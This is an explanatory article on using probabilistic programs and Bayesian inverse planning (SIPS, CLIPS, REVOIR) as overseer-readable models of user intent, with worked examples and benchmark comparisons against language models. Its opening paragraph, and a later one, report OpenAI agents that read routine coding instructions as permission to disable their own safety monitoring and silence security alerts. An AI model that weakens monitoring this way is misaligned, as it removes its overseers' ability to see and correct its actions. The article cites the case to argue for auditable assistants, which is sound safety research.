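# Can probabilistic programs serve as auditable models of user intent in AI assistants?

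## What is a probabilistic program, and how can it describe what a user wants?

AI assistants write code, tidy files, fill in web forms and answer mail for people. The instructions they get are nearly always incomplete, so an assistant has to estimate what its user is trying to achieve. In most assistants today, that estimate isn't written down anywhere, so nobody can check it before the assistant acts on it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In one case, they treated an instruction not to send messages during a search of old chats as a reason to silence alerts to the security team.

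*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for writing, coding, design and similar open-ended work, and found that these systems rarely represent the user's intent as an object that the user can inspect, revise and reuse. Older systems had something similar, because they matched a user's behaviour against a fixed library of plans or actions. Newer systems let users ask for nearly anything, and often there is no longer a list of possible intentions to inspect.

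One proposal is to return to writing intentions down, but in a more flexible form, as probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program makes random choices, and can be run in reverse to infer which choices probably led to an observed output. For an assistant, the output is the user's behaviour and the choice of interest is the user's goal. A programmer writes a short description of how a person with a given goal would act. The assistant runs this description in reverse on the user's actual behaviour to get a probability for each goal. An overseer (anyone who checks the assistant's behaviour, such as a developer, an outside auditor or the user) can then read both the description and the probabilities.

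### Running a program in reverse

Most programs give the same output every time they get the same input. A probabilistic programming language adds instructions whose results vary by chance. The simplest is a function called flip, which *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* introduces as a simulated coin toss in its chapter *Models, simulation, and degrees of belief*. Each call returns true or false, and if the coin is fair, about half of a thousand calls will return true. An older chapter of the book, on generative models, treats flip both as a procedure that draws samples and as a description of how probable true and false are. Likewise, a longer program built from such calls both simulates something and defines the probability of everything the simulation could produce.

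Such a program is a generative model. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, define the term as a model of how some probabilistic process generates the data that one observes. One can draw new observations from it, and one can also query it about observations already in hand. Querying it is what an assistant needs to do, and it involves three probabilities. The prior is the probability of a goal before any evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the user has that goal. The posterior is the probability of the goal once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

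P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the total probability of the action across all the goals, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. When the user takes another action, the old posterior becomes the new prior and the calculation repeats. The assistant's intent estimate is its current set of probabilities over what the user is trying to achieve.

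Bayes' rule has nothing in it about people. To supply the likelihood, the programmer needs a theory of how someone with a goal picks an action, and the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people take cheaper routes to their goal more often than expensive ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost)

The expected cost is the time, effort or risk the user can expect from this action until they reach the goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by their sum. The parameter β measures how reliably the user picks the action with the lowest expected cost. At β = 0 the formula describes someone who acts at random, and as β grows it approaches someone who never makes a mistake. Modellers avoid that extreme because a single clumsy action would then have probability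 zero under the user's true goal, and no later evidence could raise that goal's probability above zero.

A planner works out actions from a goal, while inverse planning infers which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula together are enough for this inference.

### One copied file, worked through

Suppose an assistant watches a user handle large files, and the user wants either to free disk space or to back the files up. Three actions are available. The costs below are invented, but they reflect how each action affects each goal. If the user wants to free space, deleting a file does so at once, while copying it frees nothing and leaves more to clear away later. If the user wants a backup, copying does the job directly, and deleting does serious damage that the user must first undo. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula turns the costs into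 probabilities.

| Action | Cost when freeing space | Probability | Cost when backing up | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 1 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.01 |
| move | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.27 |
| copy | 3 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.72 |

The 0.72 comes from dividing exp(−1) = 0.368, the value for copying, by the sum over all three actions, exp(−5) + exp(−2) + exp(−1) = 0.510.

Now the user copies a file. The two goals start out equally probable, at 0.5 each. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 for backing up and 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 for freeing space. Dividing 0.36 by the sum of the two gives a posterior of 0.89 for backing up. If the user copies a second file and the costs stay the same, 0.89 replaces 0.5 as the prior for backing up, and the posterior rises to 0.98. But actions can change the costs. Once every file has a copy, making another does not help back them up, so a fuller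 program would recalculate the costs after each step.

A single deletion would instead have lowered the probability of "back up" to 0.02. A single move would have left it at 0.52, close to its starting value, because moving a file carries the same penalty under both goals.

The whole model fits into ten lines of pseudocode:

```
costs = { "free space": { delete: 1, move: 2, copy: 3 },
          "back up":    { delete: 5, move: 2, copy: 1 } }
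beta  = 1

define user(n):                                  # a user who takes n actions
    goal = draw from { "free space": 0.5, "back up": 0.5 }        # prior
    repeat n times:
        draw action with weight exp(-beta * costs[goal][action])  # likelihood
        output action

infer goal given user(1) outputs [copy]          # "back up": 0.89
infer goal given user(2) outputs [copy, copy]    # "back up": 0.98
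```

The code above the last two lines simulates users, each with a goal that leads to an action. The last two lines work backwards from an observed action, here copying a file, to the user's probable goal. The crudest way to do this is to run user(1) ten thousand times and discard every run that ends in a deletion or a move. Roughly 5,000 of the simulated users want a backup, and about 3,607 of them copy a file. The other 5,000 want free space, and about 450 of them copy a file. Of the 4,057 runs that remain, 3,607 began with the goal of backing up, which is 89 per cent. Working systems use much faster methods designed to give the same answer.

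The answer depends heavily on the prior, the value of β and the list of goals that the programmer chose. If only one user in ten makes backups, the prior for "back up" should be 0.1, and a single copy then raises it to just 0.47. If users are more erratic than the program assumes, so that β should be 0.5, the probability of "back up" after a copy drops from 0.89 to 0.75. The program also has no goal for sending a file to a colleague, so when a user copies a file for that purpose, the assistant will still conclude with a probability of 0.89 that the user is making a backup.

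The program also cannot represent a user who has not decided what they want. Ram and colleagues distinguish people who have a specific answer in mind but have not conveyed it from people who have yet to form one and do so through the interaction. An even split in probability between two goals could describe either kind of user. A direct question would help someone who has decided, but someone who hasn't may need to see a few options first.

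### Four checks

"Auditable" is a loose word, and people use it for anything from a published source file to a formal proof. Applied to an assistant's model of its user, it can mean that an overseer is able to make four checks:

1. What does the assistant assume about its user? In the example the assumptions are two goals and nine numbers: two priors, six costs and β.
2. What has it concluded? The overseer can read off the current intent estimate, which after one copy is 0.89 for "back up".
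3. Why did it conclude that? Copying is eight times as probable for someone who is backing up as for someone who is freeing space, so one copy multiplied the odds by eight. An overseer who doubts one of the costs can change it, rerun the program and see how much depended on it.
4. Does it act on the conclusion? The overseer can establish that the intent estimate drives what the assistant does.

The ten-line program only returns probabilities, so the assistant also needs a rule for acting on them. Suppose a developer has it offer to set up a backup once the probability of that goal passes 0.95, and ask the user until then. The assistant should ask after one copy and make the offer after two. If it starts deleting files instead, something else in the system is choosing its actions, and the readable model of the user doesn't explain them.

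An assistant can pass all four checks and still be wrong about its user, because a clearly stated cost can still be badly wrong. But the overseer at least knows where to look for the mistake and can correct one number without changing the rest.

An end-to-end learned assistant, such as a chatbot built on a language model, has no such place. Its developers train a large neural network on text, and then on human demonstrations and feedback, until its responses suit the people who use it. The network learns to infer what users want, but no line of code holds a prior and no variable holds the goal. The inference is spread over the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. If asked what the user wants, the assistant will produce a plausible sentence, but that sentence may not match whatever drives its behaviour. The assistant does have a breadth that the ten-line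 program lacks. Nobody has to list the goals in advance, so a user who copies a file for a colleague need only mention the colleague. Using probabilistic programs instead makes the four checks possible, but it gives up some of this breadth, or at least requires extra work to recover it.

### Where the proposal comes from

Cognitive scientists developed the method to explain how people can tell within seconds what a stranger is trying to do, and it was only later used to build assistants. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes probabilistic models as the dominant way to represent this ability mathematically, and cites 2009 work by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum on inferring goals from actions. Researchers began writing such models as programs because it was convenient. Andreas Stuhlmüller developed the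 idea in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, under Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman. Goodman and Stuhlmüller also created WebPPL, a small probabilistic language that runs in a web browser.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applies these tools to inferring what a person wants. It starts from a weakness of the Boltzmann formula, which treats every departure from the best plan as random noise. Real departures are often systematic, because people hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. A common model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the effect. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

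Evans and colleagues wrote this kind of person as a WebPPL program of about twenty lines. One function, `agent`, draws an action with a weight that depends on the action's expected utility, using the Boltzmann formula with benefits in place of costs. A second function, `expUtility`, computes that utility by calling `agent` again to simulate what the agent would do next. A single line represents the tendency to give in to temptation by multiplying each reward by the discount factor. Anyone who thinks the user has no such weakness can set `k` to zero.

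Their test case was a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and branches of a donut chain. A walker sets off towards the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Across three such outings, the walker ends up with donuts twice and at the café once. A program without discounting infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. The program with discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people maps of this sort and asked them to rate possible explanations. Those involving temptation got the highest ratings. Because the walkers were fictional, the experiment compares the program with human onlookers but doesn't test how well it would do with a real person's choices.

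For auditing, the program's form matters more than the numbers. Evans and colleagues used a program partly because it makes the assumptions clear and partly because it makes different departures from perfect planning easy to try out. In slides on the same work, they described a long-term aim of having machines understand people's preferences better, so that they can help more with high-stakes decisions in new circumstances. Evans and Stuhlmüller later wrote an online textbook with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Evans worked, announced it as a guide to richer models of human planning, with code that readers can edit and run on the page.

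By 2024 the idea had grown into a general programme for assistants. Collins and colleagues call for "thought partners", systems that understand their users, that users can understand, and that share a model of the world with them. They want developers to engineer these qualities explicitly rather than leave them as "emergent and potentially brittle properties" of networks trained for other purposes. Probabilistic programs appeal to them partly because people can inspect and edit the models piece by piece. Their article proposes a direction and illustrates it with case studies, but it does not test whether people benefit from inspecting such a model. They also acknowledge that a good model of a person is as useful for surveillance or manipulation as it is for assistance, and making the model readable does not reduce that danger.

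Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author of that article who is now at the National University of Singapore, has gone furthest in building such assistants. Zhi-Xuan's MIT thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), presents the assistants SIPS, which infers goals from actions, and CLIPS, which also uses spoken or written instructions. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* (2024) describes the underlying idea, which is to model people as approximately rational, infer a distribution over their goals from what they do and say, and help them even while the goal remains uncertain. Zhi-Xuan next plans to build a web-browsing assistant, which the grant proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* schedules as a browser extension for the project's second year, along with a special language for describing websites to the planner.

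Zhi-Xuan's main argument for this approach is that assistants based on language models are unreliable because they misjudge what users want, plan badly and take unsafe actions without approval. The point about planning is now weaker, since it rests on the language models of 2023 and 2024, and their successors plan and complete long tasks far better. The point about misjudging users still holds. OpenAI's agents, for example, were capable of doing the work, which in one instance was to migrate a program to a new setting, but they misread their instructions. Better planning would not have corrected that mistake, but an overseer who could see the agents' interpretation before they acted might have corrected it.

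AI safety researchers have also taken an interest in this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Zhi-Xuan and Tenenbaum, argues that testing alone cannot show that an advanced system is safe, because testers may miss serious failures. It points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The paper calls for developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. An assistant's surroundings include its user, so a written model of the user would form part of the world model. A proof is only as reliable as the model it starts from, so there is a strong reason for someone to read that model. In February 2026, a seminar series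 devoted to this agenda posted a talk by Zhi-Xuan, *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*.

The advocates are fairly closely connected. Tenenbaum supervised both theses and co-wrote the articles by Collins, Dalrymple, Chandra and their colleagues. These ties are not an argument against the proposal, but they mean that much of the favourable evidence comes from people who already use this approach.

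The group's newest tool is memo, a programming language that Chandra and colleagues made only for reasoning about minds. Words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses" are part of its grammar. Specialised languages restrict what a programmer can write, but they make certain bugs impossible and programs shorter, which could leave an overseer less to read. Several laboratories already use memo to model how people reason about one another. Chandra and colleagues distinguish the language, which contains general principles about minds, from the programs written in it, which describe particular people in a particular situation. A person or a machine still has to write each program.

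## How does an assistant infer a goal from such a program and act on it?

In the file-copying example, the programmer entered six costs by hand. Nobody can do that for a task with thousands of possible situations, so working assistants calculate the costs with a planner. To find an action's cost for someone with a given goal, the planner works out how that person could best continue afterwards and adds up the steps.

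Inferring a goal with the Boltzmann formula is slow because it requires a score for every available action under every goal, and the usual methods calculate all of these before the user acts. The formula also treats mistakes as random noise, whereas people often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead to know how good each route is.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which addresses both problems by assuming that the user plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again.

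### A user who plans a few steps ahead

The simulated user in SIPS has a goal and a partial plan. While the plan covers the current situation, the user follows it. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, the user searches for a way to continue it.

This search is imperfect in two ways. First, it has a budget, which is the number of situations the user considers before settling on a plan. The program draws the budget at random, so that medium-sized searches are common and very long ones are rare. Second, the user does not always explore the most promising situation next:

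P(explore situation s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

Here f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. This resembles the Boltzmann formula, but the randomness is in planning rather than acting. Once a SIPS user has a plan, they carry it out exactly.

The main test bed is a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. A player wants one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key opens one door and then disappears. In one example, a player who wants the blue gem needs two keys from the bottom of the maze, but uses the first key on a door that leads closer to the gem and gets stuck. SIPS explains this mistake well as the result of planning that stopped too early, while methods that assume people always reach their goals cannot explain it. SIPS rules out the red gem when the player walks past the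 door to it, and concludes that the goal is the blue gem when the player opens the first door on the way there. An assistant using this inference would treat the stuck player as still wanting the blue gem and needing help to get it.

In another example, the player sets off without a key they need and has to turn back for it. SIPS switches to the correct gem once the player turns round. A Boltzmann model still gives the wrong gem a higher probability, because it treats backtracking as fairly ordinary noise.

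### Updating the hypotheses

There are far too many possible plans to consider them all, so SIPS uses sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a limited set of weighted hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. Whenever the user does something, SIPS goes through these steps:

1. It extends any plan that has run out, using the same short-sighted planner that it attributes to the user.
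2. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of what it has just observed. A hypothesis that predicted the user would go left loses weight if the user goes right.
3. If a few hypotheses now hold nearly all the weight, it copies those and drops the weakest.
4. It can then try out changes, either by swapping in a goal close to where the user now is, or by replanning from the moment when a hypothesis and the user's behaviour parted ways. This lets a discarded goal come back.

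A goal's probability is the share of the total weight held by the hypotheses that contain it. SIPS saves time by extending a plan only when the user's behaviour has reached the end of it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a Boltzmann method that computes each goal's best actions in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first from three quarters of the user's behaviour, and its average computing time per step.

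| Task | Possible goals | SIPS correct | Boltzmann correct | SIPS time | Boltzmann time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 s | 1,069 s |

Taxi has only 125 possible situations, so calculating everything in advance is easy and works better. Intrusion Detection, in which the goals are attacks on a set of servers, has about 10³⁰. The Boltzmann method did no better than guessing in Intrusion Detection and the maze because its calculations had not converged.

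A fairer comparison is with a version of the Boltzmann method that was given, in advance, the situations the user would pass through. After three-quarters of the user's behaviour, this version beat SIPS in all four tasks, scoring 80 to 100 per cent. No real assistant could have that information, but the result suggests that SIPS's lead over the standard Boltzmann method comes mainly from using computing time well, and less from modelling the user more accurately. SIPS did do better early on. In the maze, it was right 74 per cent of the time after a quarter of the behaviour, compared with 44 per cent for the Boltzmann version with advance information.

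Most of the behaviour in these tests came from simulated planners, and the imperfect ones used the same model that SIPS assumes. When five people solved the problems, SIPS identified their goal correctly 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in Block Words. In a separate pilot, eight people watched ten recordings and judged what the player wanted. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgments, compared with 0.51 for the better-informed Boltzmann method. These results are encouraging but come from very few people. By 2025, Zhi-Xuan reported that SIPS ran faster than real time and could handle hundreds of possible goals.

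### Adding words

SIPS observes a user's actions but cannot interpret instructions or help. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes Cooperative Language-guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS), which does both. Its test bed is a two-player version of the maze. A human player wants one of four gems, and a robot can fetch keys and open doors but cannot pick up gems.

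The program describes how the human comes to move and speak:

1. **Goal.** The human wants one of the gems, and each is equally probable at the start.
2. **Joint plan.** The human works out how the two players together could reach that gem. The program applies the Boltzmann formula to pairs of actions, one for each player.
3. **Actions.** The human carries out their own part of the plan and expects the robot to do the rest.
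4. **Command.** At any step, the human may decide to speak. The program runs the plan forward, keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and picks up to three of them at random. It then removes the names of particular objects, which leaves a command such as "robot hands human a key; the key is red".
5. **Words.** A language model turns the command into ordinary English, guided by 18 examples.

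The joint plan is a deliberate simplification. A fuller model would have the human reason about the robot's beliefs, including its beliefs about the human, and so on. CLIPS avoids this regress by assuming that the human thinks of the pair as a team with one plan.

To infer the goal, CLIPS runs the program in reverse. The language model does not have to write anything at this stage. For each possible command, it supplies the probability that someone would express that command in the words the human actually used. CLIPS then updates every hypothesis:

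new weight ∝ old weight × P(human's action | joint plan) × P(human's words | joint plan)

P(words | joint plan) = sum over all commands of P(words | command) × P(command | joint plan)

In the maze, CLIPS evaluates every combination of four gems, four sets of action costs and 33 values of β, or 528 in total. The different costs allow for people who would rather leave the work to the robot. Evaluating every combination gives exact answers but becomes impractical when there are too many goals, plans and commands.

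The language model in these maze experiments was curie, a small version of GPT-3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose a model that had not been further trained on instructions or human preferences, because such training tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident. OpenAI had shut curie down by January 2024, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. The rest of the program is plain code, but the language model is as opaque as any other.

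### Three red keys

In one test problem, the human takes some steps and then asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" The maze has three red keys, so a robot that takes the request literally cannot tell which one to pass.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how CLIPS resolves such a case. Suppose the best joint plans for the yellow and red gems have the robot hand over a red key, while those for the blue and green gems don't. Suppose also that the human's steps so far fit the yellow or blue gem better than the red or green one.

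| Gem | Prior | P(steps given gem) | P(words given gem) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| red | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| blue | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| green | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00 |

The steps alone would give the yellow gem a probability of only 0.45, and the words alone 0.49, but together they give it 0.82. The command mentions only the key's colour, so the choice between red keys depends on the joint plan, which specifies the one the human needs for the yellow gem. In the actual problem, CLIPS inferred that the human wanted the yellow gem and fetched that key, Key 2.

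CLIPS also handles incomplete requests. In another problem, the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. The program allows for such requests because it models people as mentioning only some of the actions they have in mind.

### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

The update above uses the human's actions but not the robot's. Including the robot's actions leads to a serious error, even though the joint plan covers both players.

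Suppose one gem is behind a door that only the robot can open, while the human can reach another gem alone. Under the plan for the first gem, the robot would nearly always be heading for the door, so the probability that it stands still on a given step is, say, 0.1. Under the plan for the second gem, the robot has nothing to do, so that probability is 0.9. Now the robot waits for two steps because it is unsure which gem the human wants. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, the probability that the human needs no help rises from 0.5 to 0.99. This gives the robot a reason to keep waiting, which it will then count as further evidence.

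The robot doesn't know the human's plan and acts on its own guesses, so it is a mistake to treat its behaviour as a product of that plan. The file assistant from the earlier example could make the same mistake. If it made two copies on its own initiative and counted them as the user's, it would raise the probability of "back up" from 0.5 to 0.98, although the user had done nothing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix this with the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It marks the robot's actions as interventions from outside the human's plan, so the model doesn't treat them as evidence of the goal behind that plan. The model still accounts for how those actions change the world. If the robot opens a door and the human walks through it, only the walking is evidence about the human's goal.

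An outside observer, unlike the assistant itself, can learn about the goal from the assistant's actions. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) presents a forerunner of CLIPS that watches a human and a robot who are already pursuing a shared goal. Both follow the same plan, so the actions of both are evidence about the goal. The model's conclusions had a correlation of 0.965 with those of human onlookers. If a developer reused the model's update rule inside the robot, the robot would wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the goal. This error is visible in the code as a single term in a formula.

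### Choosing what to do

Once it has probabilities for the goals, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = sum over all goals of P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

In one problem, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both gems. Suppose the goal is the blue gem with probability 0.66 and the green gem with probability 0.34, and failure has a penalty of 40.

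| Action | Cost if blue | Cost if green | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| open Door 2 | 10 | 40 | 20.2 |
| open Door 3 | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |

CLIPS opens Door 3 because this keeps both gems within reach, even though the route is slightly longer. An assistant that acted only on the most probable goal would open Door 2.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried an assistant that picks one goal at random, according to the probabilities, and pursues it. It opened Door 2 about two thirds of the time. Across the household problems described below, its precision (the share of its chosen actions that were right) was 0.59, against 0.87 for the expected-cost rule. The random method did better in one maze problem, where the human had acted inefficiently and CLIPS had confidently inferred the wrong goal. The expected-cost rule led to the wrong action there, while the random method sometimes led to the right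 one by luck. So the expected-cost rule protects the user when the assistant is uncertain about the goal, but offers little protection when it is confident and wrong.

CLIPS also never asks a question. It evaluates its options for each goal as if both players will know that goal from then on, so its calculation gives no value to finding out what the human wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, 2026) addresses this with a system called REVOIR. REVOIR simulates the answers a user might give to a question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble.

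Suppose the file assistant's user needs ten minutes to undo an unwanted backup but only one minute to answer a question about whether they want it, and the answer settles the matter. After one copied file, the probability that the user does not want a backup is 0.11, so going ahead would waste 1.1 minutes on average, and the assistant should ask. After two copies, the expected waste is only 0.2 minutes, so it should go ahead. The assistant acts once the probability of "back up" passes 0.9, a threshold calculated from these times instead of chosen by a developer. If the user could cancel the backup with one click, it would be better to act without asking even after one copy.

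In a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. General-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. REVOIR is flexible because it uses language models to propose possible intentions, score them and simulate the user. As a result, although its decision rule is still explicit, its model of the user is no longer a program that someone can read.

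### How well CLIPS did

The main experiment had 30 maze and 25 household problems. In the household simulator, a human might put three plates on a table and say, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that the human needs three of each. For the maze, 100 people each watched 15 problems, marked the gems the human player might want, and said how the robot should help.

| Method (maze problems) | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's goal judgments |
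|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Average human rater | 0.67 | – |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

A perfect score was impossible because some problems left the goal uncertain even to an ideal observer. A typical rater's correlation with the average rating was 0.85, and CLIPS's was higher. Its choices about how to help correlated with people's at 0.96. Both kinds of evidence mattered, and with actions alone CLIPS did barely better than guessing among four gems.

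The household problems had between six and twelve possible goals, and CLIPS gave the true one a probability of 0.63. It always fetched everything the user needed, though it sometimes brought extra items. When the assistant used only the user's words, used only the user's actions or took instructions literally, the user and assistant needed 26 to 68 per cent more steps in the maze than with CLIPS, and 30 to 48 per cent more in the household.

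These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The researchers wrote the instructions and chose the goals, and CLIPS helped a simulated player who followed a joint plan of the kind that CLIPS expects. The human raters only watched, so nobody in the experiment received help with a goal of their own. The correlation of 0.93 therefore means that CLIPS interprets a stranger's behaviour much as people do. The results do not show whether people interpret strangers' behaviour correctly outside a maze.

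### Newer language models on similar tasks

The comparison with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, is now dated, and it was also uneven. CLIPS received an exact description of the maze in code, while GPT-4V received only a picture of the final moment. GPT-4V mentioned keys that didn't exist and missed which doors blocked which gems. Its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise sensible, so its low score probably reflects errors in reading the image more than an inability to infer goals.

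The closest thing to a rerun is *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on an extended set of the two-player mazes. It also tested a new system, LIRAS, in which a small language model translates the rules and pictures into code and a successor to SIPS does the inference. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a correlation of 0.81 with human judgments and LIRAS had 0.78, a difference too small to mean much. The older GPT-4o had 0.36. When Ying and colleagues split the human raters into two halves, the correlation between the halves was only 0.73, so neither o3 nor LIRAS had much room for improvement.

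Language models had therefore caught up on this task by 2025, but o3 was less consistent elsewhere. When a rule change allowed players to reuse keys, o3's correlation was 0.52 and LIRAS's was 0.75. In a task about a student choosing between food trucks, o3 scored 0.45 on inferring what the student wanted, and LIRAS scored 0.75. Ying and colleagues also removed the inference engine from LIRAS and had the small language model draw the conclusions from the same code. Its score on the two-player mazes fell to 0.53, so much of LIRAS's performance there depended on the explicit inference.

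In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty of vision by using text. They gave language models a list of candidate goals and some of a planner's actions across four planning tasks. They compared the models with a conventional algorithm that checks how many of a goal's necessary steps have already happened.

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions visible | Correct with all actions visible |
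|---|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion parameters) | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |

An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the method ranked joint first. This rule inflates GPT-OSS's score in the first column, because the model named almost five goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the conventional algorithm. Its result with all actions visible is more impressive, because by then it had narrowed its answers to 1.3 goals. GPT-4o barely used the extra evidence.

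Surprisingly, GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's best model, did worse than GPT-OSS, a small open model. The prompt required scores before any written explanation, and GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000. GPT-5.4 may have reasoned less before it answered. It and its successors would probably do better with more room to reason.

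Language models now also handle many ambiguous instructions well. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had to fill in what a speaker left unsaid. When the speaker reliably expected them to do so, they chose the interpretation that fitted the context in 98, 92 and 89 per cent of cases respectively. Interpreting the request for a red key takes the same kind of skill, although working out which key is useful in the maze also requires planning.

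Another approach is to train a language model to imitate inverse planning. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a small model for proposing goals that make a person's observed actions probable. In the gridworld tasks, a planner calculates those probabilities. After training, the model lists possible goals and their probabilities in a single pass, without running a planner. Zhang and colleagues found this faster and more accurate than methods that plan explicitly each time. An overseer can still read the model's estimate of intent, but can no longer trace it back through a calculation.

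Accuracy on small, well-defined tasks is therefore a weaker argument for probabilistic programs than it was in 2024. Explanations still favor probabilistic programs. Ying and colleagues prompted o3 to justify its answers and found factual mistakes and illogical steps, even where its ratings resembled people's. Gusmão and colleagues found that all the models they tested had trouble matching their scores to their stated reasons. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote that no candidate goal involved a certain block when several did. In CLIPS, by contrast, the probability of each gem is the product of terms that an overseer can look up one by one.

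## What can an overseer check in such an assistant, and what stays hidden?

To audit an assistant like CLIPS, an overseer needs its program, a log of what the user did and said, and the probabilities the assistant computed after each step. The overseer can then do the four checks by reading some numbers and recalculating others.

### Carrying out the four checks

An overseer can read the assumptions directly from the program, but the value of β means little by itself, because doubling every cost and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. The predicted behaviour is easier to judge. The file-copying program predicts that someone who wants a backup deletes a file about once every 76 actions, and anyone who knows the users can say whether that is plausible.

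The program that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote for CLIPS also has settings that are easy to overlook, including how likely the human is to speak at any step, how far ahead the program looks for things the human might ask for, and which kinds of action are worth mentioning. This last list differs from one environment to another. If it left out unlocking doors, CLIPS could infer very little from a request to unlock one.

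The assistant's conclusion is the posterior, which it can record after every step. Suppose the file assistant's user copies a file, moves one, copies another and then deletes one. If the costs stay fixed, the log looks like this:

| Action | Odds of "back up" multiplied by | Probability of "back up" afterwards | Final probability without this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 8.0 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
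| move | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| copy | 8.0 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| delete | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

The multipliers show the reasons for the conclusion, and the last column comes from rerunning the program with one action removed. Without the deletion, the assistant would be almost certain that the user wants a backup, so the overseer should check how the program treats deletions. It gives them a penalty of 5 for someone making backups because it assumes that deleting a file destroys something they want to keep. But this user may have deleted the original of a file they had just copied. Lowering the penalty to 3 raises the final probability from 0.58 to 0.88.

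In a maze, the overseer can drop a step's factor from the calculation but keep its effect on the maze, as CLIPS does with its own actions. Removing the step entirely would not work, because a player who never picked up the key could not have opened the door.

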